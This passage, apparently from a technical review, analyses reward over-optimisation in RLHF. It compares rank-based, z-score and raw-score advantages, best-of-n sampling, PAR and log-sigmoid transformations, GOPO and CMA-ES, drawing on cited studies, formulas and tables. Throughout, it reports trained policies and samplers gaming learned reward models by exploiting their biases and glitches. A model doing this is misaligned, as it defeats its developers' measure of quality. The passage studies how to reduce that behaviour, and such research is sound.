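Updates based on ranks or z-scores are about the same size in every row. Updates based on raw scores shrink only fourfold, because the errors keep the scores spread out. Raw scores therefore offer less protection than the first table suggests.

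Independent errors partly cancel out over many prompts, but a consistent bias does not. Suppose two kinds of answer are equally good and equally common under the reference policy, but the reward model scores one kind 0.001 higher. With a KL penalty of weight 0.1, the best policy on raw scores makes that kind 1.01 times as common as the other. If reference quantiles replace the raw scores, the two kinds have values of 0.75 and 0.25, and the ratio rises to 148. Ranks within a large group sampled from the current policy, also scaled from 0 to 1, give the same ratio. A reference quantile levels off once the policy's responses outscore nearly all reference responses, but it still magnifies a trivial preference if the reference responses score almost alike.

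### Z-scores and Adam

GRPO's z-scores have the same fault. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied GRPO training of image generators, where reward models often give nearly equal scores to the images for one prompt. Dividing by the group's small standard deviation then turns negligible gaps into full-sized advantages, an effect they call "illusory advantage". With one reward model, scores kept rising while the images grew unnaturally dark, and with another the images became over-saturated.

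Their remedy replaces each image's score with its win rate, the share of the other images in the group that it beats according to a pairwise comparison model. This reduced reward hacking and raised the overall score on their own benchmark by 5.84%. The selection pressure still does not fade, because if the comparisons are consistent, four images always have win rates of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, which the method normalises to about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The remedy changes the reward model as well as the scale, so the gain may come from the comparison model ordering similar images more reliably.

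*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes a recommender whose reward is the share of people who named a recommended item. Rewards are normalised within each group of lists, so if only one list scores, it gets the same advantage whether one person in 40 named its item or all 40 did. In one run of a 3-billion-parameter model, the KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. But a 2-billion-parameter model with a control on length trained normally, and normalising each group even helped, so such a failure is a worst case rather than the usual outcome.

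The problem can also arise with hand-written rewards. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) considers agents that receive a small extra reward for intermediate steps. When every attempt in a group fails, their rewards differ only by this extra amount, and normalisation scales the difference up to full strength.

Developers can leave out the division, which is how Dr. GRPO differs from GRPO according to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026). They can also drop uninformative groups, as DAPO does when all attempts at a problem succeed or all fail. *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (2026) examines whether such a filter can stop working when it uses a score with extra terms instead of plain correctness. A learned reward model seldom gives exact ties, so a filter on its scores would need a minimum gap, and the right minimum depends on the score scale.

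Even without the division, Adam can restore some of the pressure, because it divides each step by √v, its running measure of the gradient's size. If the gaps shrink on all prompts, v eventually shrinks too, and the steps grow back. With the usual memory setting of 0.999, √v takes at least 1,386 steps to halve. After a sudden tenfold fall in the gradient, the step size would drop to about 10% of its former value, then recover to 16% after 1,000 steps and 77% after 5,000. At this setting, Adam therefore restores little of the pressure in a run of a few hundred steps, but much more in a long one. With a setting of 0.95, √v can halve in 27 steps.

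Adam does not remove differences in scale between prompts, so when training uses raw scores, prompts with negligible score gaps still contribute little to the update. If the loss has a separate KL term, that term makes up a growing share of the gradient as the raw gaps shrink, so the policy tends to settle.

### An argument for constant pressure

Niu, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Absolute to Relative*, adopted ranks to keep the gradient from vanishing. When a program marks answers right or wrong, the policy learns from a group of answers only if the group contains both. In their training runs, the share of these mixed groups fell below 40% in later stages. Ranking the responses lets the policy also learn from groups whose answers are all right or all wrong.

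For tasks without a reliable check, their reward is

(number of places − place) / (number of places − 1)

so the best response gets 1 and the worst 0. For tasks with a check, they add a small bonus to the mark of 0 or 1:

bonus = c × tanh(number of places / place − 1)

With four correct responses, the bonuses are 0.995c, 0.76c, 0.32c and 0. If the developer then divides by the group's standard deviation, c cancels out, so a tiny bonus affects the update as much as a large one. Niu and colleagues limit the damage by capping how far an update can penalise a correct response.

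On writing tasks, converting the scores of two learned reward models into ranks improved on GRPO in most domains. Constant selection pressure can evidently help while the ranking still reflects quality. Benchmark scores at the end of a run are weaker evidence about what happens if training continues after the ranking has become unreliable.

### Rewards that flatten out

Developers can instead keep the scores but transform them so that each additional point counts for less. Two such transformations use the logistic function S(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)).

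Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, call a response good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response. Their target policy multiplies each response's reference probability by P(good)^(1/τ). The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies it by exp(reward/τ), so the two match if the reward is the logarithm of P(good). Under the Bradley-Terry formula this gives the centred log-sigmoid transformation:

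transformed reward = ln S(r − r_ref)

An extra point of score adds about 0.95 to the transformed reward when the score is three points below the reference, 0.5 at the reference and 0.05 three points above it. If two responses would beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time, optimising raw scores with τ = 1 multiplies the probability of the second relative to the first by ten. Optimising the transformed reward with the same τ multiplies it by 1.01.

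For helpfulness, they set r_ref at the estimated 85th percentile of the reference policy's scores for each prompt. They then trained policies using PPO with various KL penalties. At every level of KL divergence, two separate judge models preferred the outputs of policies trained on the transformed reward. Those policies also took fewer shortcuts, such as formatting answers as lists or telling users to consult a professional. Subtracting r_ref without the log-sigmoid made no difference, and applying the log-sigmoid with a fixed reference of zero made results worse.

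The S-shaped curve that Fu and colleagues tested is called Preference as Reward (PAR):

PAR reward = average of S(r − r_ref) over the reference responses

The PAR reward equals the reward model's estimate of how often people would prefer the response to a reference response. Unlike the log-sigmoid, it has a lower limit as well as an upper one. In a PPO comparison, the log-sigmoid reached a length-controlled win rate of 47.6%, far above that of raw scores but well below PAR's. In a second epoch, PAR's win rate stayed high, while min-max rescaling's declined.

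Fu and colleagues also found that the reward model's estimates tracked an outside judge's win rates up to about 0.8 and became unreliable above that, which supports flattening the reward near the top. However, PAR did little to raise the best checkpoint's win rate. Its main benefit was a longer period in which stopping training gives a good policy.

*InfAlign*'s calibration replaces a response's reward score with an estimate of its quantile among the reference policy's responses. Balashankar and colleagues used PPO to train policies on this calibrated reward. On helpfulness and harmlessness, these policies had higher win rates for a given KL divergence than policies trained on uncalibrated scores or with three other methods. On summarisation, they matched the best of those alternatives.

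Their direct test of reward hacking is less convincing. They inserted a phrase, such as "Sure" for helpfulness, at the start of the preferred responses in the training data, then put it in the rejected responses in the test data. Calibrated reward models stayed more accurate than uncalibrated ones. But exact calibration never changes which of two responses to a prompt scores higher, so it cannot by itself explain the gain. They also did not train a policy against these reward models.

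Penalising low scores more steeply can matter more than flattening high ones. In *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) transformed a harmlessness reward r to ln(1 + r) above zero and 2r below it, then added an untransformed helpfulness reward. Excluding ties, a judge model rated the resulting policy more harmless than one trained on the plain sum in 75% of comparisons. Removing the logarithm changed the results only modestly, but removing the steeper slope below zero severely reduced helpfulness.

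### What ranking does to a flattened reward

Suppose four responses to a prompt score 4, 5, 6 and 7 points above the reference response.

| Points above reference | PAR reward | PAR reward minus mean | Z-score of raw score | Z-score of PAR reward | Rank weight for either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.982 | −0.0110 | −1.34 | −1.64 | −2 |
| 5 | 0.993 | +0.0003 | −0.45 | +0.05 | −0.67 |
| 6 | 0.998 | +0.0045 | +0.45 | +0.68 | +0.67 |
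| 7 | 0.999 | +0.0061 | +1.34 | +0.91 | +2 |

PAR shrinks the gap between the best and worst responses from 3 points to 0.017. Z-scores restore most of the selection pressure, although the best response gets less weight than before. This may be another reason why PAR helped less under GRPO. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the win rate ended at about 0.62 with PAR and 0.52 without it, after falling in both runs. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, raw scores did slightly better than PAR, at 0.84 to 0.81.

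The transformation does not change the ranks, and neither does the log-sigmoid or any other strictly increasing function applied to the scores for one prompt. A developer who ranks responses within each prompt therefore gains nothing from PAR.

The transformation matters if the developer averages the scores before ranking, as in CMA-ES, because it limits how much one extreme score can shift the average. But CMA-ES still ranks the averages, so a lead of 0.001 in mean PAR reward counts as much as a lead of 0.5.

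The transformation also matters if the developer adds two rewards before ranking. In an example from Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, one response beats the reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while another beats it 45% of the time on helpfulness and 99% on harmlessness. Their raw totals are equal, but the first has the higher log-sigmoid total. Best-of-n sampling on the transformed total, with up to 191 samples, more often produced responses that were both helpful and harmless.

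Hard clipping behaves differently because it creates ties. If every response to a prompt scores above the cap, averaging the tied ranks sets every rank weight to zero and removes the selection pressure. If the code instead breaks ties by sampling order, the weights stay at full size but become arbitrary. Fu and colleagues found that a lower fixed cap reduced reward hacking under PPO, though they did not use ranks in that test. A suitable cap depends on the reward model's scale, so a developer who uses one to reduce selection pressure loses ranking's invariance to that scale.

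### Ranking under noisy evaluation

A candidate's score can also vary from one evaluation to the next. CMA-ES ranks the highest-scoring candidate first, even if it was only lucky. Its step size, σ, does not reliably shrink when noise determines the order, because the step-size rule keeps σ the same when the evolution path has the length expected under random ranking.

*Robust Black-Box Optimization for Stochastic Search and Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Hüttenrauch and Neumann, 2024) adds that ranking changes the objective. A method that ranks single evaluations favours candidates that usually win, even if their average score is lower. In one of the paper's tasks, a simulated robot arm reaches into a hole whose depth varies between 0.98 and 1.02 metres. The reward rises as the arm reaches deeper but drops sharply if it hits the ground.

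In a simplified version, the reward is 1 plus the depth reached in metres, or at most 0.25 after a collision. An arm that aims for 0.97 metres always scores 1.97. An arm that aims for 0.99 metres collides a quarter of the time and averages at most 1.56, but it beats the first arm in 75% of single comparisons. An aim of 0.995 metres averages at most 1.34, but it beats 0.99 in about 67% of comparisons, counting two collisions as a tie. Ranking therefore moves the search step by step towards the ground.

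CMA-ES behaved much like this in the experiments. Without noise and with a reward at every time step, it got closer to the bottom than its competitors, though many of the candidates it tried collided on the way. With noise, it settled on solutions that hit the ground, and it did so consistently when the task reward came only at the end of each attempt.

Hüttenrauch and Neumann's alternative, CAS-MORE, uses the size of the scores. It fits a quadratic surface to the scores of current and past candidates, then moves the search distribution to where that surface is higher on average. Limits on the KL divergence between successive search distributions keep each move small. Fitting one surface to many evaluations averages out much of the noise, and a collision lowers the surface by an amount that reflects its penalty. In the hole task, CAS-MORE kept a safe distance from the ground. In simulated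 table tennis with a varying ball speed, it returned about 90% of balls to the target zone, compared with about 60% for CMA-ES.

Factors other than ranking could also have contributed to that gap. A policy-gradient method that does not rank candidates also returned only about 60% of the balls, and CAS-MORE, unlike CMA-ES, reuses old samples and limits its updates. On benchmark functions without noise, CAS-MORE and CMA-ES performed similarly overall.

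CAS-MORE would also be hard to apply to language models. A full quadratic surface has 136 coefficients for the 15 parameters of the hole task, but about 1.6 million for the 1,800 that Korotyshova and colleagues tuned. Because CAS-MORE uses the size of the scores, outliers can distort the fit. In a version of the hole task with a very large collision penalty, it succeeded only after Hüttenrauch and Neumann added a procedure that clips extreme scores. The optimiser cannot use size to distinguish a large penalty for a real collision, which is useful information, from an equally large score given to gibberish by mistake.

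### Errors that repeated evaluation cannot remove

Evaluating each candidate several times and ranking the averages reduces noise but takes more computation. For a language model, much of the noise comes from the choice of prompts and the random sampling of responses, so scoring more responses helps. It does not correct errors in the reward model, which normally gives the same text the same score every time.

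Suppose candidate A's responses are on average 0.1 points better than B's, and the scores of each candidate's responses have a standard deviation of 1. The reward model is either unbiased or overrates B's style by 0.2 points. If the candidates' scores are independent and their averages are roughly normally distributed, the chance that A ranks first in each case is as follows.

| Responses scored per candidate | Unbiased reward model | B overrated by 0.2 |
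|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59% | 41% |
| 100 | 76% | 24% |
| 10,000 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 0% |

If the reward model is biased, more evaluations make the wrong ranking more certain. Enlarging the batch to stabilise CMA-ES therefore also helps it exploit the reward model's small, consistent errors. CAS-MORE has the same limitation, because fitting a surface to many scores smooths out noise but preserves any consistent overrating of a feature.

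## Best-of-n sampling and ranked advantages against ordinary policy gradients

Best-of-n sampling, the simplest rank-based method, keeps the highest-scoring of n responses from the reference policy. In practice it regularly over-optimises, even though it uses only the order of the scores, so ignoring their size is not enough to prevent over-optimisation.

### How far best-of-n moves from the reference policy

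Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability that best-of-n returns a response y when no two responses have the same score:

probability of y = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

F(y) is the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the share that score lower. Best-of-n returns y when y is among the n draws and none scores higher. The formula depends on the scores only through these two shares, so only the order of the scores matters.

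If every single response is very unlikely, the reference quantile u of a random response is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Best-of-n then makes a response at quantile u more likely by a factor of n·uⁿ⁻¹. With n = 10, the top response becomes ten times likelier, while a response at the median becomes about fifty times less likely. The average of ln u over the chosen responses is −1/n, which gives the KL divergence:

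KL = ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula is only an upper bound on the divergence, though many papers have used it as if it were exact. In their simplest example, a model has two equally likely outputs. Best-of-n can at most make it choose the better one every time, which gives a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula grows without limit as n rises. The error is small when repeated responses are rare. If no response has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For n = 1,000 and δ = 10⁻⁸, that is 0.02 nats.

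They also proved that the win rate of best-of-n against the reference policy is at most n/(n + 1). When there are no ties, the win rate equals this bound, because one further response from the reference policy beats the chosen response only if it is the best of all n + 1, which by symmetry has probability 1/(n + 1). This win rate is measured by the proxy reward, so it can approach 100% while the gold reward falls.

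Suppose that, like the gibberish in the earlier example, a bad response comes up once in a thousand draws, and that the reward model scores this glitch above everything else. Best-of-n returns the glitch whenever it appears among the n draws:

chance of returning the glitch = 1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

| n | KL divergence (upper bound) | Proxy win rate (upper bound) | Chance of returning the glitch |
|---|---|---|---|
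| 10 | 1.4 nats | 90.9% | 1% |
| 100 | 3.6 nats | 99.0% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 nats | 99.9% | 63% |

Going from 100 to 1,000 samples raises the proxy win rate by less than one percentage point and makes the glitch more than six times as common.

The size of the glitch's lead doesn't affect these chances, but it does affect a policy trained on raw scores with a KL penalty. If all other responses score about 0 and the penalty weight τ is 1, the optimal policy produces the glitch with the following probability.

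| Lead of the glitch | Share under the KL-penalised policy | Share under best-of-100 | Share under best-of-1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 | 0.27% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 5 | 13% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 10 | 96% | 9.5% | 63% |

Best-of-100 is much safer than the penalised policy when the glitch's reward lead is 10, but much more dangerous when the lead is 0.1. Ranking therefore protects against a glitch only if the reward model overrates it by a wide margin and the glitch is rare enough that n samples are unlikely to include it.

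### The 2022 curves for best-of-n and PPO

Gao and colleagues made the best-known comparison between best-of-n and a policy gradient, using GPT-3 models. Their gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, a tenth of which they kept for validation. In most experiments the policy had 1.2 billion parameters. They scaled the gold scores so that the starting policy averaged 0 and the standard deviation was 1.

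Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these formulas fitted the gold reward well:

best-of-n: gold reward = d × (α − β·d)

PPO: gold reward = d × (α − β·ln d)

The coefficient α describes the early gain and β describes how quickly further optimisation erodes it; both differ between the two methods. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 samples. They then ran best-of-60,000, at about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the result well. The PPO formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails near the start of training.

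Setting the derivative of the best-of-n formula to zero puts the peak at d = α/(2β), where the gold reward is α²/(4β). With made-up coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, or 4 nats, which takes about 148 samples. The gold reward there is 1.00. It falls to 0.95 at 1,000 samples, about seven times as many, and to 0.66 at 60,000. The loss at 1,000 samples is small partly because the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n.

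For PPO, the gold reward peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where it equals β·d. If the formulas held indefinitely, the gold reward would fall back to its starting level at 4 times the peak's KL divergence under best-of-n and at about 7.4 times under PPO.

The gold reward rose and then fell under both methods, although best-of-n uses only ranks and PPO used the raw scores. A better reward model helped both, and β shrank smoothly for both as the proxy grew. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance, and optimising against them gained little. The size of the policy mattered less. The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than the smaller one because it started from a higher level, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

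### Comparing the methods by KL and by proxy reward

PPO uses far more KL than best-of-n, so a graph of gold reward against KL divergence misleadingly makes best-of-n appear to optimise and over-optimise much faster. Best-of-n stays close to the reference policy, and its divergence grows roughly with ln n. Each PPO step starts from the policy produced by the previous step, and without a KL penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

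Some of that movement doesn't affect quality. Suppose the reference policy makes 20 independent stylistic choices, such as opening with "Sure" or "Of course", and picks each option half the time. If training fixes each choice to one option at random, the policy moves by 20 × ln 2, or 13.9 nats, and its answers are as good as before. That is more than the divergence of best-of-60,000 sampling. A small change in the right place can also alter a policy's behaviour considerably while adding little KL divergence.

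The result of Beirami and colleagues also implies that Gao and colleagues may have overstated the KL divergence of best-of-n for prompts with short, common answers, because they used the formula to compute it. Correcting this would widen the difference in KL use between the two methods.

Plotting gold reward against proxy reward avoids these problems, because both methods optimise the proxy reward. On this scale, PPO at first needed a larger increase in proxy reward than best-of-n to achieve the same gold reward, but it reached a higher gold peak. The published graph cuts off the PPO curves at a proxy reward of 1.6, so it does not show how the methods compare above that.

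This is evidence against the idea that using ranks alone makes a method resist over-optimisation better. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of ranking, because best-of-n can return only what the reference policy already produces, while PPO can learn to give answers that the reference policy would almost never give. Gao and colleagues also noticed that PPO's limit on each update seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit KL penalty, but they did not know why.

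Matching policies by average proxy reward can be misleading when a few scores are extreme. A policy that scores 1 on every response has the same average as one that scores 0 on 99% of its responses and 100 on the rest. Researchers comparing ranks with raw scores could also match policies by their proxy win rate against the reference policy, which no extreme score can dominate.

### Newer experiments with best-of-n

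*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) repeated the gold-model design with openly available models. A 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model wrote 12,600 responses to each prompt. The gold model was AlpacaRM, trained on human preferences. The proxies had only 44 million parameters and were trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with a quarter of the labels flipped in half of the conditions. In some runs, the gold reward again rose with n and then fell.

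They also offer a theorem about the shape of the curve. As n grows, it says, the average gold reward either keeps moving in one direction or turns exactly once, whatever the gold reward is, provided it is bounded and non-negative. That is too general. Suppose the gold reward is 1 for responses with a reference quantile between 0.90 and 0.99 or above 0.9999, and 0 for all others. The average gold reward of best-of-n is then

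(0.99ⁿ − 0.90ⁿ) + (1 − 0.9999ⁿ)

| n | Average gold reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 0.70 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 |
| 100,000 | 1.00 |

The curve turns twice, but the theorem holds if the gold reward, plotted against the proxy's quantile, itself turns at most once. This condition is more plausible for an average over many prompts than for a single prompt. Gao and colleagues likewise found a cleaner trend in average gold scores than in the scores for individual questions.

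Khalaf and colleagues use the theorem to locate the peak. They collect proxy and gold scores for a sample of responses, convert the proxy scores to quantiles, and solve for the n at which the average gold reward stops rising. They need the gold scores only once, and suggest taking them from a stronger model that is too expensive to use routinely.

The same procedure can tune soft best-of-n, which chooses at random but favours higher-scoring responses. Here it chooses each response with probability proportional to exp(λu), where u is the response's quantile. A small λ makes the choice nearly uniform, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n. The rule uses quantiles, so it still ignores the size of the scores, but the developer can now draw more samples without selecting more strongly. With λ = 10, the one-in-a-thousand glitch makes up at most about 1% of the output, even if n is a million.

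To test this, the researchers constructed a proxy that agreed with the gold reward except among its highest-scoring responses, where a higher proxy score meant a lower gold reward. Even when this reversal affected only the top 5% of responses, the softer rule with the best λ yielded about 10% more gold reward than ordinary best-of-n at about 50 samples or more. Both rules use only ranks, so the gain came from weaker selection.

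Khalaf and colleagues also connect best-of-n with RLHF through best-of-Poisson, which uses a random number of samples (one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution). They calculated that, for the same average quantile, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the minimum. A policy trained on reference quantiles with a KL penalty would reach that minimum if training were perfect. The gold reward rose and fell under best-of-Poisson too. As the KL penalty weakened, a perfectly trained policy would therefore follow nearly the same curve.

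### How the error grows with the number of samples

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, derived how much gold reward best-of-n can lose. They compare its result with that of a better policy, and call the shortfall regret. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the proxy on the reference policy's responses, and let C measure how well the reference policy covers the better policy's responses. C is the average, over the better policy's responses, of how many times likelier they are than under the reference policy. For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constant factors, once n is large enough relative to C,

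regret ≤ C × ln(1/ε)/n + √(n × ε²)

As n grows, the first term shrinks because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good response, and the second term grows because a larger sample is also more likely to contain one that the proxy overrates. Best-of-n makes no response more than n times as likely, so the mean squared error among the chosen responses is at most n times ε².

With ε = 0.001, the second term is 0.01 for 100 samples, 0.1 for 10,000, and 1, the whole range of the reward, for a million. This is a worst case, and a given reward model may do much better. But Huang and colleagues also constructed problems in which best-of-n loses about this much, up to logarithmic factors. In those problems, the proxy is wrong about responses that the reference policy rarely gives.

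Even with the best n, best-of-n sampling has a worst-case regret proportional to ε^(2/3), while the best possible algorithm achieves a regret proportional to ε. For ε = 0.001, the difference is a factor of ten.

Huang and colleagues' own algorithm reaches the better rate, and it uses the size of the scores. It aims for the density ratio

density ratio = (score − λ)/β, or 0 if the score is below λ

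where λ makes the probabilities sum to one and β sets how cautious the algorithm is. A response's probability thus grows in proportion to its score above the threshold, much more slowly than the exponential growth under a KL penalty. For a fixed β, the guarantee does not get worse as n increases.

The same rule also works on ranks, so this is not an argument for using the size of the scores. If reference quantiles replace the scores, the largest possible density ratio is √(2/β), or 10 for β = 0.02. The algorithm avoids the decline because β controls the strength of selection separately from n, whereas in ordinary best-of-n, n controls both the strength of selection and the amount of computation.

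In experiments on GSM8K with an open reward model and several policies, the accuracy of best-of-n rose with n and then fell, while its proxy reward stayed high. The accuracy of the new algorithm hardly declined. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same rise and fall on GSM8K. To prevent the fall, it uses another form of pessimism, which means assuming the worst about options one knows little about. Accuracy then kept improving as n increased.

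Results need not decline at large n if the reward model is good enough. Aminian and colleagues used best-of-n to select among a 1-billion-parameter model's responses to prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, with another language model as the gold judge. Results got worse at large n with a weak 7-billion-parameter reward model, but not with a stronger 8-billion-parameter one. Unlike Huang and colleagues' bound on regret, theirs depends on the proxy's largest error instead of its average error, and it does not grow indefinitely with n, because further samples can do no more damage once the sample includes the response the proxy scores highest.

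### Ranked advantages and the size of the update

Best-of-n differs from PPO in so many ways that comparing them cannot show what ranking contributes. A cleaner test keeps the policy gradient and changes only the advantage. Choi and colleagues did this in GOPO, which replaces GRPO's z-scores with evenly spaced advantages from 2 to −2.

Ranking can add only limited protection, because z-scores already have a maximum. In a group of eight, an enormous outlier gets a z-score of √7, or 2.65. GOPO gives it 2, but GOPO's advantages are larger on average. If both sets are rescaled to a root mean square of 1, the outlier gets 1.53 under ranks and 2.65 under z-scores. Ranking therefore reduces the push towards an extreme glitch by about 42%, relative to the overall size of the update. If the eight scores are evenly spaced, the two methods give identical advantages after this rescaling.

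The difference in average size affects the comparison with GRPO. Choi and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions, that the random part of the gradient has a variance proportional to the mean of the squared advantages. For z-scores that mean is always 1. For G evenly spaced values between −2 and 2, it is

4(G + 1)/(3(G − 1))

This is 2.22 for groups of four, 1.71 for the groups of eight in their experiments, and 1.51 for groups of sixteen. It approaches 1.33 as the group grows. They suggest that the larger gradients explain why GOPO's KL divergence grew faster than GRPO's on the summarisation task.

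That explanation may be incomplete, because Adam would largely cancel such a constant factor unless the loss also includes a separate KL penalty. Either way, GOPO differs from GRPO in update strength as well as in its use of ranks. A control run could remove the difference in strength by multiplying GRPO's z-scores by 1.31, the square root of 1.71.

### What GOPO's results say about over-optimisation

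Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, chat and follow instructions. Each training step used 128 prompts, with eight responses per prompt. The reward model was an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, except in one chat experiment that used QRM, a reward model based on Llama. The smallest Qwen3 model trained for 500 steps and the larger ones for about half as many.

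GPT-5 judged summaries and chat responses from GOPO and GRPO on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and the method that won on most criteria won the comparison. The table gives GOPO's win rate, with ranges covering three sampling temperatures, which control how random the responses are. The last column compares the final GRPO policy with an earlier GOPO checkpoint that had the same validation reward.

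| Task and policy size | All checkpoints, equal steps | Final checkpoint, equal steps | Equal validation reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 1.7 billion | 51–62% | 53–58% | 52% |
| Summaries, 4 billion | 46–60% | 49–54% | 50% |
| Summaries, 8 billion | 52–61% | 54–58% | 52% |
| Chat, 1.7 billion | 47–57% | 50–54% | Not reported |
| Chat, 4 billion | 47–60% | 52–55% | 52% |
| Chat, 8 billion | 46–59% | 56–59% | 53% |

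GOPO usually beat GRPO at equal numbers of steps, though seldom by much. Its training and validation rewards were also higher throughout, and it needed about half as many steps to reach the same validation reward, which is a practical advantage. But the validation reward is still a proxy, because it comes from the same reward model as the training reward, applied to new prompts.

At equal validation reward, GOPO's lead over an even split shrinks to between 0 and 3 percentage points. Most of its lead at equal training steps therefore seems to come from faster optimisation. If ranking made the policy much less prone to exploit the reward model, GOPO should still win clearly in this comparison.

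The trend in GOPO's win rate during training varied between experiments. In summarisation with the 4-billion-parameter model, its win rate averaged 56% over the first 40% of training and 50% over the last 30%, which suggests that GRPO caught up. In chat with the same model, GOPO's lead grew in the second half of training, and in summarisation with the largest model, its lead stayed roughly constant.

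None of these comparisons shows whether ranking delays or reduces a fall in gold reward. A win rate only compares two policies with each other, so it would stay the same if both got worse at the same pace. Choi and colleagues did not follow the gold reward past a peak, and their comparisons at equal validation reward cover one pair of checkpoints in each experiment. They also did not compare the two methods' win rates at equal KL divergence.

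The instruction-following task provides a more independent measure, because a program checks whether a response obeys explicit instructions, such as avoiding commas or keeping to a length limit. The program doesn't check whether the response is otherwise good. The best GOPO checkpoint of the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored higher than the best GRPO checkpoint at every sampling temperature, and GOPO reached its best scores earlier. This suggests that GOPO has a higher gold peak on one task for one model.

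Choi and colleagues also print some summaries from the GRPO and GOPO policies side by side. In one post, a dieter with headaches says they still drink coffee, so caffeine withdrawal could not be the cause. At several points in training, the GRPO policy's summaries wrongly state that the dieter avoided caffeine. Late in training, the GOPO policy's summary correctly states that the dieter had ruled out caffeine as a cause. A few selected examples cannot show that ranking reduces such errors, but counting unsupported statements as the proxy reward rises would be a useful measure of over-optimisation.

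### Ranked rewards from language-model judges

Two later methods rank responses by having a language model compare them, instead of sorting them by score. Both reportedly outperformed methods based on individual scores, but neither result is a clean test of reward hacking.

*RankBuffer* (2026) ranks each new response against a stored list of earlier responses to the same prompt, ordered by quality. After training with these ranks, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy scored 82.8 on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, compared with 72.7 after GRPO on individual scores and 31.1 before training. However, the same 30-billion-parameter model judged both the training responses and the benchmark responses. A policy that had learned to exploit this judge would also score highly, so the benchmark is more like a second proxy than a gold reward.

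In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared two rewards computed from the same reward model. The baseline reward was the model's probability that a response was better than a single response from the current policy. The ranked reward was the number of other responses in the group that the response beat. With a 3-billion-parameter reward model and a policy that reasoned before answering, the ranked reward raised the score on AlpacaEval 2 from 31.4 to 36.4, and the score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems with known answers, from 44.8 to 45.6. But each ranked reward uses several comparisons and each baseline reward only one, so part of the gain may come from the extra comparisons.

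They also tried ranking each response against responses from a fixed reference policy. This generally worked as well as ranking within the current group, or better, which they attribute to a more stable standard of comparison. The benchmark scores measure the policies after training, so they do not show how the gold reward changed as the proxy reward rose.

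## CMA-ES and gradient ascent on the same learned objective

To compare CMA-ES with gradient ascent fairly, researchers have to run both on the same learned score and judge the results by a separate measure. The most direct comparison, from 2022, used engineering designs, not language models, and neither method consistently outperformed the other.

### Eight design problems with a separate evaluator

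Trabucco, Geng and colleagues (2022) built *Design-Bench*, a benchmark for finding good designs using only a fixed dataset of past designs and their measured quality. For each task, they fitted a neural network to the dataset. An optimiser then searched for designs that the network scored highly, and an evaluator that the optimiser could not consult scored the results. The network corresponds to the reward model in RLHF, and the evaluator supplies the gold reward. However, the network was trained on measurements instead of comparisons, and no KL penalty kept the search near the data.

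The goal in two of the eight tasks is to design a short DNA sequence that binds strongly to a given protein. The other six involve designing a molecule with a high value in a laboratory test (ChEMBL), the architecture of an image classifier, a superconductor that works at high temperatures, the body shapes of two simulated four-legged robots (Ant and D'Kitty), and the 5,126 weights of a controller for a hopping robot. The evaluator looks up real measurements for the DNA, trains the image classifier, and simulates the robots. For molecules and superconductors, the evaluator is itself a learned model. Its ranking of held-out examples correlates with the measured ranking at 0.71 for molecules and 0.92 for superconductors.

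A score of 0 corresponds to the worst design in a larger dataset and 1 to the best. On most tasks, the researchers withheld the best designs from the optimisers. The evaluator scored 128 designs from each method, and the table gives the highest of these scores, averaged over eight runs. REINFORCE is a basic policy gradient method that weights each sampled design by its learned score.

| Task | Best design in the data | CMA-ES | Gradient ascent | REINFORCE |
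|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF Bind 8 (DNA) | 0.439 | 0.953 | 0.977 | 0.948 |
| TF Bind 10 (DNA) | 0.467 | 0.670 | 0.657 | 0.663 |
| ChEMBL | 0.605 | 0.085 | 0.307 | 0.164 |
| Architecture search | 0.436 | 0.985 | 0.433 | −1.895 |
| Superconductor | 0.400 | 0.465 | 0.518 | 0.481 |
| Ant | 0.565 | 1.214 | 0.293 | 0.266 |
| D'Kitty | 0.884 | 0.724 | 0.874 | 0.562 |
| Hopper | 1.000 | 0.604 | 1.035 | −0.020 |

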